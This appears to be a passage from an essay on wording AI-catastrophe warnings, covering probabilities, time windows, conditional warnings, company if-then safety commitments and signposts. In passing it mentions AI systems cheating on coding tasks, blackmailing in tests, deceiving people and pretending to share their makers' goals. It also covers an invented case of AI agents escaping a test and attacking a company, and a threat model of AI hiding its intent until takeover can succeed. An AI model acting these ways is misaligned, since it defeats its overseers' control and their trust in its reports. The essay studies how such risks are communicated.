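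One reader of the essay raised a further difficulty. A probability that is useful for deciding on precautions should describe what happens if nobody takes any. That is easy to imagine for asteroids, but it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. An author can at least state the assumption, as Kestin and Soares did when they asked people to imagine companies carrying on largely unimpeded.

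### A die with three hidden faces

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a probability alone is the wrong tool, but he wants to add numbers instead of removing them. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank.

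Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have one. Lohn calls the extent to which your evidence supports a star Belief, which is 1/6 because you know of one star among the six faces. He calls the share of faces that could have a star Plausibility, which is 4/6 because you know that only two are blank. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three faces you haven't seen. If somebody showed them to you, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all become the same number.

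With AI, most of the relevant information is missing. Lohn considers a group of forecasters who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%. They might have had complete information about a process that ends badly one time in four, in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Or they might have had hardly any information, with evidence of 0.1% for extinction and 0.3% against. A quarter of that evidence points to extinction, so the probability is again 25%, but Plausibility is 99.7%. A government would want to know which of these the forecasters meant. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

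Those are good questions, but the answers are risky to include in a public warning. Lohn admits that they are still attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. A newspaper would surely print the 99.7%. Ten years without a catastrophe would do almost nothing to refute a claim that extinction was 99.7% plausible, so the claim has much the same problem as saying that extinction "could" happen. An author can give readers most of the benefit in a sentence: "This is a guess, because there is little direct evidence either way."

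### Leaving the number out

An author who leaves out a number is still judging how likely the harm is, but readers can't see that judgement. If a reliable precaution costs 1% as much as the catastrophe it would prevent, a government still has to decide whether the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%, even if no one states that figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor make judgements of this sort themselves. They advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast without a number. Another reader asked how they could be so confident after arguing that nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also asked why they recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but don't require that policies also help if the risk is high. When they objected to Khan's 15%, they said it was about a thousand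 times higher than anything they would call optimistic. That works out at 0.015%, and they probably could not have explained the size of the disagreement without a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about the burden of proof. They argue that it falls on people who want the state to restrict others' freedom, not on those who oppose the restriction. If so, neither an unsupported 10% nor an unsupported "could" should be enough to shut down an industry. Although they disagree with the 2023 statement by industry leaders, they praise it as "admirably blunt" for doing without numbers. The statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories must have thought the risk was large enough to deserve that priority, but readers can't tell how large they thought it was.

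### A wide range with reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor are not asking forecasters to stop publishing. They want each forecast to come with a clear account of how the forecaster reached it and what evidence went into it. An author warning of the invented AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 might write:

"I estimate 10%, and I think anything from 2% to 30% is defensible. The estimate is this high because AI agents have already escaped from a test and attacked another company. I didn't go higher because that attack killed nobody, and companies have strong reasons to keep control of their own products. There is no good data on catastrophes like this, so the figure is my judgement."

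Someone who disagrees with this author can say which reason is wrong, and if a reason proves wrong, readers can expect the estimate to change. If 2030 ends without the harm, the reasons are already on record, so the author doesn't have to supply the same ones afterwards. The range probably doesn't hurt the author's credibility, since people in the advice studies didn't mind ranges, and in the experiments on failed forecasts ranges did no worse than single figures.

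But the range gives less guidance than the 10% does. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss is worth taking if the risk is 10% or 30%, but not if it is 2%. Campaigners will quote the 30% and sceptics the 2%. Nobody can score the forecast afterwards unless the author has said which figure counts, so the example starts with one. A very wide range, such as 0.1–90%, is hardly more informative than the word "could".

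The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%. An author could honestly publish that as the range of expert opinion, but a reader considering a precaution that is worth taking if the risk is at least 1% would still have to ask what the author believed.

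## Stating a time window

A probability of harm needs a time window. A 10% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2027 is a far more urgent warning than a 10% chance by the end of 2100, which comes to only about 0.14% a year if spread evenly from the start of 2027.

A window also gives readers a date on which to judge the warning and stops the author from extending it indefinitely, but only if the closing date stays fixed. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026, so his window closes in September 2036. If a newspaper repeats the phrase in 2029 without the original date, its readers would reasonably think the window closes in 2039.

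If an author keeps repeating a warning about "the next decade", its end date keeps moving and never arrives. Someone who writes "10% within the next decade" in January 2027 and again in January 2031 may sincerely think that the yearly risk hasn't changed. But the two warnings together cover 14 years, and at that yearly risk the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is about 14%. A fixed date, such as "by the end of 2036", avoids this problem, and a later warning can have its own closing date without replacing the old one.

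### How the risk is spread

Suppose an author writes in January 2027 that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2036. Four years pass without one. What should the author say about the remaining six years?

If the annual risk *r* is constant, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all ten years is (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05%. The chance of a catastrophe in the remaining six years is then 1 − 0.9^0.6, or about 6%.

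But the author may have thought the early years were fairly safe and put only one of the ten percentage points in the first four years. After four years without the harm, the remaining chance would then be 0.09/0.99, or about 9%. If the author had put nine of the ten points in those years, the remaining chance would be 0.01/0.91, or about 1%.

So the same sentence is consistent with a remaining risk of 1%, 6% or 9% in January 2031. A precaution that costs 8% as much as the catastrophe would be worth taking at 9% but not at 6%. Four years without the catastrophe can't show which figure is right, because they were very likely under all three assumptions (91%, 96% and 99%). If the author never said how the risk was spread over the window, the author can pick 9% afterwards to keep people worried, and a critic can pick 1%.

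Volcano forecasters have the same problem. Bebbington's *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of volcanic eruption onsets* gives three forecasts that all imply even odds of an eruption within 50 years: it could come at any time in the next 100 years, it will come in 50 years, or it will come either this year or in 100 years. After one quiet year, someone who believed the last forecast could relax for decades, while someone who believed the first would have learned almost nothing.

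Hubinger worries mainly about future models, so most of the risk he describes probably falls later in the decade, but readers had to infer this. An author can prevent the argument by adding a few words about timing, such as "a 10% chance by the end of 2036, with only about 1 percentage point of that before 2031".

### How people read a window

For *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) surveyed 179 people, about half of them scientists and many of the others from emergency management. In one question, volcanologists gave a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption. Some participants saw the wording "in the next 10 years" and others saw "within the next 10 years". Participants rated how likely an eruption was in particular years, on a seven-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain".

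Of the people who read "in", 23 rated an eruption more likely in year 10 than in year 1, 6 rated it less likely, and 45 rated both years the same. With "within", the numbers were 16, 8 and 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doyle and colleagues suggested that "within" might stop people from seeing the danger as greater towards the end of the window. They called the result preliminary and reported no direct comparison of the two wordings.

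The ratings also show that many people overestimated the risk in the first year, a mistake that could matter more for AI. If the yearly risk is constant, a 68–88% chance over ten years is only about 11–19% in any single year, which is "unlikely" on the survey's scale. Yet 65% of the people who read "within" rated an eruption in the first year as "likely" or higher. Some of them may have applied the ten-year chance to each year separately. A reader who did that with "10% within the next decade" would be assuming a 10% chance every year, or about 65% over the decade.

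Participants also rated year 15, which was outside the window. The "in" group rated it slightly higher than year 1 (4.77 against 4.60). That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the forecast didn't rule out year 15. A critic who announces in 2037 that AI has been proved safe would be inferring more from the window than these participants did.

A later study did not support the advice to write "within". In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions* (2014), Doyle, McClure and colleagues tested windows of less than a week. People again thought the event less likely today than later in the window, but this time using "within" made no difference. Scientists did not differ significantly from other participants.

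Earthquake forecasts produced a similar pattern. McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, asked 102 people in Wellington and 98 in Christchurch, New Zealand, to read expert forecasts and estimate the risk at different points in the time window. In Wellington, people thought an earthquake was more likely towards the end of a 50-year window. In Christchurch, where the forecast was about a large aftershock, their estimates rose at first and then levelled off. The early rise was a mistake, because aftershocks become less frequent with time.

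For AI, readers who expect most of the danger late in the window may well be right, since the most worrying systems don't exist yet. But they may put off precautions that take years to prepare. McClure and colleagues found that people's stated likelihood of preparing for an earthquake stayed constant across the window even when their estimates of the risk did not. This is some reassurance, though people who say they would prepare may not do it.

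An author can give the chance for more than one period, so that readers have less to work out themselves. The US Geological Survey's aftershock forecast page, for example, shows the chance of aftershocks of different sizes over a default period and lets users choose a different one.

### Asking for a chance or a year

An author can state a time window by fixing the year and giving a probability ("There is a 10% chance by the end of 2036") or by fixing the probability and giving a year ("The chance reaches 10% at the end of 2036"). These are logically the same forecast, but people asked for a probability don't always agree with people asked for a year.

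Surveys of AI experts have asked either for the year by which AI would reach a given probability or for its probability within a given number of years. An early survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked for the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answer for 50% was 2050. The 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) randomly assigned researchers either that kind of question or one asking how likely the AI was within 10, 20 and 50 years.

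In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system that can feel and perceive would exist (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The subject differs from catastrophe, but the wording problem is the same. Each person answered only one version of the question, and the median answers in the table show how far apart the answers can be.

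| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Researchers gave a 70% chance by 2100 when the question specified the year, but when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, they also chose 2100. The public's answers were even less consistent, with 60% by 2100 in one version and 90% by 2075 in the other. Answers for the next few decades were much more consistent. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the dates at which the curves reached 50% did not differ significantly between the two versions.

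The gap at the far end probably exists because people who had to name a year could not answer "never". Asked separately, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that such an AI would never exist. Someone who believes that can't honestly name a year by which the chance reaches 90%.

This problem is worse for most warnings of catastrophe. If an author thinks the total chance of a catastrophe is 10%, there is no year by which it becomes more likely than not, and an author asked for one would have to invent it. A warning of an unlikely harm should therefore name a year and state the chance of the harm happening by then. Asking for the year by which something reaches a given probability makes more sense when the author expects it to happen eventually, such as AI reaching a certain level of ability.

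### The case for giving no date

Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky is as certain of disaster as anyone in the field, but he dislikes naming years. In the discussion under his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he complained of people "trading their stupid little timelines as if they were astrological signs". A timeline here is an estimate of when very powerful AI will arrive.

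Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, why he avoids naming particular years. He thinks doing so is bad for clear thinking, and fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than the intuitions behind them. He also worries about how such dates affect other people's mental health. The essay opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that AI would match human intelligence in about 2010. An imaginary Yudkowsky objects that this sounds very hard to predict correctly, and an imaginary Moravec reasonably answers that the same could be said against any forecast.

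Dates can also distort people's plans. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who abandon projects that might do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turn out to be worse.

Yudkowsky's essay mainly criticized a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated when "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would become possible. Yudkowsky replied that neither of them knew, but that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

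One reader replied that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own. The reader pointed to an even-odds bet from 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and to a tweet from December 2022. The tweet said that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of the child living to see kindergarten. A child conceived that month would start kindergarten in about September 2028, so the reader took the tweet to mean even odds that everyone would be dead by late 2028. The reader argued that if AI able to destroy humanity arrives only after 2037, these implied forecasts will look worse than Cotra's explicit ones.

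This was harsh on Yudkowsky, because the tweet was meant to cool excitement about ChatGPT by saying that powerful AI would take surprisingly long, and "a fair chance" could mean almost anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report and the dispute about it, says that the bet was not totally serious. But Yudkowsky had conceded in his essay that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. If a speaker doesn't say when they expect disaster, people who want to know will infer a date from the speaker's jokes and bets.

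Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, told the podcast AXRP (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones are worth making even when each detail is unlikely, partly because other people can then say where they disagree. Cotra's report, for example, was specific enough for Yudkowsky to attack at length.

Yudkowsky's position suits his own warning better than it suits most. He and Soares claim that superintelligence will kill everyone if anyone builds it, whenever that happens, so their warning can't be proved false until someone does. An author who thinks the chance is 10% and wants money spent on precautions this year needs to persuade people that the danger is near enough to justify the cost, and so has to give some idea of when, even if it is only "I would be surprised if this happened before 2030".

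### A year, a range or a list

An author who gives dates can choose how many to include. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. In this forecast, 2031 is the 10th percentile and 2052 is the 50th percentile, or median. The table compares this three-date format with simpler ones.

| Form | What a reader has to remember | The likely mistake |
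|---|---|---|
| "2027" | One year | Treating the year as a deadline |
| "2027 to 2047" | Two years, and the chance that the date falls between them | Assuming that the date must fall between them |
| "10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100" | Three years and three probabilities | Remembering only the middle year |

A single year is easy to remember, but readers can't tell what it stands for. It may be the median, the date by which the event has even odds of happening, or the mode, the single most likely year. The two can be far apart. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave the example of something with a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely month for it to happen first is the next one, because in every later month it may already have happened. But the chance that it has happened doesn't pass 50% until the 23rd month. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was close to its authors'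 most likely year, and the lead author's median had moved to 2028 by publication.

A range such as "2027 to 2047" shows that the date is uncertain, but not how sure the author is that the event will fall within it. A reader would probably assume that the range contained nearly all of the probability. On Cotra's figures, it would contain less than half, since the chance does not reach 50% until 2052. Adding "I think there is a 40% chance that it falls in this period" would correct the mistake, but would give the reader another number to remember.

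The list gives the most information and allows a proper test over many forecasts. Bebbington suggests looking up the chance the forecaster had given of each event happening by the date it actually happened. If the forecaster is well calibrated, those chances will be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Too many near 100% would mean that events tended to happen later than the forecaster expected.

But even people who know the subject well shorten lists. By 2025, the reader who defended Cotra was summing up her forecast as a median of 2050, and Yudkowsky was attacking "AI in median >30 years". Anyone who remembers only the median will think Cotra was badly wrong if transformative AI arrives in 2031, although she gave that a 10% chance.

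For a warning, the early date matters more than the median, because people have to prepare before the harm becomes likely. Two dates are probably enough, as in "There is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by the end of 2036, and a 1% chance that it does so by the end of 2030." The main figure comes first because a newspaper may print only one. If no catastrophe has occurred by January 2031, a reader who has both figures can work out that the author's estimate for the end of 2036 should now be about 9%.

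## Tying a warning to a capability level

Most people who warn about AI fear systems that don't exist yet, and nobody knows when those systems will arrive. An author may therefore prefer to tie a warning to what AI can do rather than to a date. Such a warning has the form "If AI can do X and safeguard Y is missing, harm Z has probability *p*."

An author could word the invented catastrophe warning this way: "If AI systems can keep copies of themselves running on stolen computers for a month, and companies still let those systems use the internet unsupervised, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe within the following two years." The two years start on the day both parts of the condition are true. A fixed end date would work badly because, if the ability arrived a week before that date, there would be almost no time for the harm to occur.

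### The arithmetic

To give an overall figure, the author also has to estimate how likely the condition is. Suppose the author sees an 80% chance that AI has this ability by the end of 2030 and, if it does, a 50% chance that the safeguard is still missing. The condition then has a 40% chance of being met. If the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening when the condition is met and can't happen otherwise, its overall chance is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%.

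That last assumption is easy to overlook. If there is also a 5% chance of a catastrophe even if the condition isn't met, perhaps because terrorists use a weaker system, the total probability is (0.4 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.05), or 11%.

Two people can agree on an overall risk of 8% but disagree about the probabilities behind it. One might put the condition at 40% and the chance of harm if it is met at 20%, while the other puts them at 10% and 80%. If the condition were met, the first would raise the overall estimate to 20% and the second to 80%. Giving the two probabilities separately also shows readers what they could change. Effective supervision of AI systems by every company would reduce the 8% to zero, even if the ability arrived on schedule.

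### Three ways it can turn out

If the author's 40% and 20% estimates are both right, the condition never comes true in 60 out of 100 possible worlds. It comes true without a catastrophe in 32, and a catastrophe follows in the other 8.

If the capability never arrives, the 20% forecast of harm stays untested, but readers can still judge the 40% forecast that the capability would arrive. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.81 for a forecast of 90%. An author who keeps predicting capabilities that don't arrive will build up a poor record, even if the forecasts of harm are never tested.

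A catastrophe after the ability arrives is strong evidence for the author's warning. A reader who had found estimates of 20% and 2% equally believable should now favour 20% by ten to one. If two years pass without a catastrophe, the same reader should favour 2%, but only by 49 to 40. Those two years are weak evidence against the warning, though the author can no longer say that the danger was never tested.

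No catastrophe occurs in 92 of the 100 worlds, and in 60 of those the condition is never met. So if the harm does not occur, the most likely reason is that the warning never applied. The author's credibility depends on whether people understand this.

### Void, false or true?

Politzer, Over and Baratgin (2010), in *Betting on conditionals*, put the question to 178 French speakers at a public library. Participants saw a picture of seven chips, of which three were square and black, one was square and white, and three were round. Some read the sentence "If the chip is square then it is black", about a chip drawn at random. Others read that Mary had bet Peter one euro on the same thing.

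Almost two-thirds of people put the chance that the sentence was true, or that Mary would win, at three in four. They had considered only the square chips, as a conditional requires. About 16% answered three in seven, the chance of drawing a chip that is both square and black. Someone who read a warning the same way would mistake the 20% for the 8%.

Participants then imagined that the chip was round. When they could choose "the bet is called off", 79% did. When they could call the sentence "neither true nor false", only 52% did, and "false" was the next most common answer. Other participants were offered only two answers. For the sentence, 47% chose "false" and 37% chose "true". For the bet, 40% chose "lose" and 13% chose "win". Some refused to pick either and wrote down why. One wrote that there was no bet, because it held only if the chip was square.

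Only about 30 people answered each of the six versions of the questions, so the percentages are rough. But *New psychological paradigm for conditionals and general de Finetti tables*, by Baratgin, Over and Politzer, also concludes that most people treat a conditional as void when its condition is false.

Most readers would probably accept that a warning remains untested if its condition was never met, as long as somebody offers them that answer. A journalist who asks whether a prediction "came true" offers only yes or no. The gap between 79% and 52% suggests that authors should word their warnings more like bets, for example by adding, "If no AI system has this ability by the end of 2030, my 20% counts neither for me nor against me."

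Readers may be less generous about AI than about chips, because they may suspect the person giving the warning, unlike Mary, of choosing a self-protective condition. Their views of the danger may also affect their verdict. *Conditionals and Inferential Connections*, by Douven, Elqayam and colleagues, reports that the strength of the link between condition and outcome strongly predicted whether people called a conditional true, false or neither. Whether someone calls an untested warning true or false might therefore depend on whether they find it obvious or absurd that escaped AI systems would kill people.

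### Could an outsider tell?

The author of a warning can fairly defend it by saying its condition has not been met only if other people can check. Soares and Yudkowsky's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has a condition but no date. The full sentence in the book, which the blogger segyges quotes in *Counting arguments and AI*, limits the claim to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. It ends with "will die", which expresses near certainty. A critical post, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, attributes to Yudkowsky a probability above 98%, and its author worries that such overconfidence has made the whole issue less credible.

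MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. An outsider could recognise the extreme case, but the word "all" leaves room to argue about whether less capable systems qualify. If an AI outdid every scientist and general but ran businesses badly, it would not meet the definition, and humanity's survival would not count against the book. If a superintelligence proved harmless, Soares and Yudkowsky could also say that its makers had used a new technique. That excuse is harder to use because the warning covers anything "remotely" like current techniques, and anything built in the next few years will probably resemble them.

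In September 2026, Paul Christiano warned that he would "expect" a permanent loss of control if superintelligence were built without "more robust alignment", which puts the chance above one-half. He said only that most people "could" then die. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he also saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term", which gives a rough time frame but no end date.

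The safeguard in Christiano's warning is harder to check than the capability, because there is no agreed measure of how robust alignment is. People may end up judging it by whether humans kept control, which would make the warning right whatever happened. Christiano joined OpenAI to reduce these risks. If he succeeds, the warning's condition will not be met, and the warning will look like a false alarm to anyone who has forgotten that it was conditional. He could prevent both problems by naming a test of alignment now.

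### Conditions in company policies

AI companies have put conditions of this kind into their safety policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model until they are. The developer does not have to give a date or a probability of harm. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never come can both accept the promise, because the sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing.

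Karnofsky's main example of a capability threshold is an AI that can advise a terrorist well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The ideal test would give the AI and some basic equipment to people with no expertise, and see whether they built a chemical or biological weapon more often than people without the AI. Nobody can run that test, because success would mean a real weapon. Researchers can substitute a harmless germ, but that is slow and expensive, so most tests only ask questions about chemistry and biology. An AI that does badly on these easy tests is clearly well short of the threshold, but doing well doesn't show whether it has reached it.

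Anthropic's models soon reached that stage. When it announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that by February 2026 the models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

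Another threshold in the same policy, for AI that speeds up AI research, is a good test of what outsiders can tell, because several have tried to assess it. Under the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this rule and another way to meet the threshold, which is to have a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

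Anthropic (2026) reworded the definition in April because readers could take "doubling" to mean doubling the productivity of researchers instead of the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace would require researchers to work perhaps ten times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. She calls that figure very uncertain.

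Within about three months, people gave five different answers to the question of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold:

| Date in 2026 | Who judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its public risk report | Not yet, but with less confidence than before |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Apparently crossed already |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its newest model | Not by this model, though that is uncertain |
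| 10 November | Anthropic, in a filing for its share offering | Yes, based on what it expects from future models |

Anthropic gave confidential data to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up below a factor of two, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version allowed for a higher value. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

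The experts could not agree even with access to the data, which the public did not have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways anyway.

The words "or expect" make sense for safety, because measurements of progress lag behind the research that causes it, but they also turn the condition into a forecast. Anthropic did not name the future models in its filing, or give a date or the size of the speed-up it expected from them, so an outsider could not check the forecast either.

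A model can also cross a capability threshold without causing the harm that the threshold warns about. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though they might have crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning. Anthropic has since acted on its concern about speed by pausing the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

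OpenAI found a simpler way to handle an unclear result. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI did not have to settle how many systems are "many", or what counts as "hardened", before it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules.

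Companies can also change a threshold that becomes inconvenient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects them to rewrite or ignore one if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants them to honour it even then, because otherwise it isn't a commitment. Readers would object in the same way if a writer changed a warning's condition after an AI had met it.

### The charge that nobody can refute the warning

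Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and that critics say will destroy the world. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) responds to Soares and Yudkowsky's book. They don't demand to see a murderous superintelligence before they will believe in one, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about the systems before it.

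Barnett and colleagues also accuse Soares and Yudkowsky of making every new observation fit. An online appendix to the book lists bad behaviour by current AI, such as blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic posts, as what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Soares and Yudkowsky consider friendly behaviour weak evidence because companies trained their AIs to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do everything on the list, so it fits "human drives" better. Both sides claim the same list as support, but it can't settle the dispute because neither said beforehand what behaviour would have counted against its view.

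Soares and Yudkowsky explain why the decisive evidence is missing. Engineers can test their ideas safely on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is strong enough, the ideas have to work the first time. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply to Mechanize, adds that AIs may not attempt a takeover unless they know they could succeed. If so, Barnett and colleagues are wrong to treat the lack of murderous chatbots as evidence against the theory, which predicts that weak systems will mostly behave.

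This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't justify near-certainty about it. If weak systems would behave well whether or not the theory is true, their good behaviour isn't evidence for or against it. For the same reason, the politeness of chatbots can't justify certainty that superintelligence will be safe. A claim that nobody can test yet may be true, but readers have good reason to be suspicious of an author who is 98% sure of it, because that requires much more evidence than being 20% sure.

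Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sudden jump from weak AIs to unstoppable ones. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. If AIs spend years in that middle range, Soares and Yudkowsky ought to be able to make some prediction about how AIs will behave there, which critics could then check.

Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades, described a version of this problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts whose forecasts had failed often argued that the conditions for them had never been met. An expert who had predicted that a country would prosper if it reformed could say, after a slump, that the reforms had not been real. Experts whose forecasts had succeeded were less inclined to question whether the conditions had been met. Other experts whose forecasts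 had failed argued that they had only got the timing wrong, or that the event had nearly happened.

The excuse that "the condition never came true" is correct in 60 of the 100 imagined worlds. It becomes suspicious when the author defines the condition only after the forecast has failed, or is the only person who can judge whether it was met.

People can also choose conditions after seeing what AI has done. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists commitments someone might have made in 2020, such as pausing AI development if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its makers' goals. It argues that AI has now met or nearly met every condition, so companies should pause. That may be a good reason for concern, but it isn't evidence of foresight, because the author already knew which conditions AI had met when choosing them.

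### Writing a condition that people can check

An author should name a task and a pass mark, because "a month on stolen computers" leaves less to argue about than "superintelligence" or "many hardened systems". Someone else should run the test and be free to publish the evidence. The author can publish the pass mark but keep the exact test questions private, since AI systems may otherwise memorise the answers in training.

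The warning should also say how to treat unclear results, which have been common so far. If "cannot rule it out" counts as reaching the capability level, the warning will sometimes apply too early, but the author can't wait to see what happens before deciding whether it applies. The warning should describe the safeguard in terms that people can check before any harm occurs, or they will infer from the outcome whether it was in place. The author should also give a probability that AI will reach the capability level by a specific date. Otherwise, someone could warn for decades about a capability that never arrives without being proved wrong.

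With those additions, the invented warning might read:

"I think there is a 40% chance that two conditions will both be met by the end of 2030. First, an AI system will have kept copies of itself running for a month on computers it broke into, in a test run by a government laboratory against professional defenders, or the laboratory will be unable to rule out that it could. Second, at least one large AI company will still let such systems use the internet without an outside auditor confirming that the company supervises them. If both conditions are met, I put the chance of a catastrophe in the following two years at 20%. If they aren't, you can judge me only on the 40%, because the 20% will be untested."

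This is too long for a headline, so the author could put the overall figure first, "about an 8% chance by the end of 2032", and give the condition after it. The figure runs to 2032 because the two-year period could begin as late as the last day of 2030.

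## Naming signposts in advance

The invented warning about AI systems that copy themselves onto stolen computers covered the period to the end of 2032. If its author names signposts, or events to watch for, before anyone knows whether they will happen, readers can judge sooner whether the author was right, and the author can change the estimate without seeming to make excuses.

Intelligence analysts have used signposts for decades. *A Tradecraft Primer*, which the CIA published in 2009, calls the technique "indicators or signposts of change". Analysts who fear a coup, for example, list what they would expect to see before one, such as the president dismissing generals or troops moving towards the capital, and check the list regularly. A written list makes it harder to explain away a sign. Around 1990, the research institute RAND built signposts into assumption-based planning, a method it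 developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions their plan depends on, pick out the ones that could fail, and decide what would warn them that one was failing.

### How much a signpost is worth

A signpost is informative if it is much more likely when the concern is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an author thinks there is a 20% chance that companies are losing control of their AI agents. The author's signpost is a confirmed case, by the end of 2028, of an agent running for a week on stolen computers outside a laboratory. The author puts the chance of such a case at 80% if the concern is right and 30% if it is wrong, since even a careful industry can have one bad lapse.

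In a hypothetical set of 100 worlds, the concern is right in 20 and wrong in 80. A case occurs by the deadline in 16 of the 20 and in 24 of the 80. The concern is therefore right in 16 of the 40 worlds with a case, or 40%, but in only 4 of the 60 worlds without one, or about 7%.

Suppose the author had instead picked a record score on a coding test, and had given it a 90% chance of happening if the concern is right and an 85% chance if it is wrong.

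| | Agent on stolen computers | Record coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the concern is right | 80% | 90% |
| Chance if the concern is wrong | 30% | 85% |
| Estimate if it happens (from 20%) | 40% | 21% |
| Estimate if it hasn't happened by the deadline | 7% | 14% |
| Average change in the estimate, up or down | 16 points | 1.6 points |

The record score would probably come whether or not the warning was right, so an author who treated it as confirmation would mislead people.

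A very rare event can be a poor signpost too. Suppose an AI attack that kills a thousand people has a 2% chance of happening by the deadline if the concern is right and a 0.1% chance if it is wrong. One such attack would raise the estimated probability that the concern is right from 20% to 83%. But an attack will almost certainly not happen in either case, so the average size of the change is only 0.6 percentage points.

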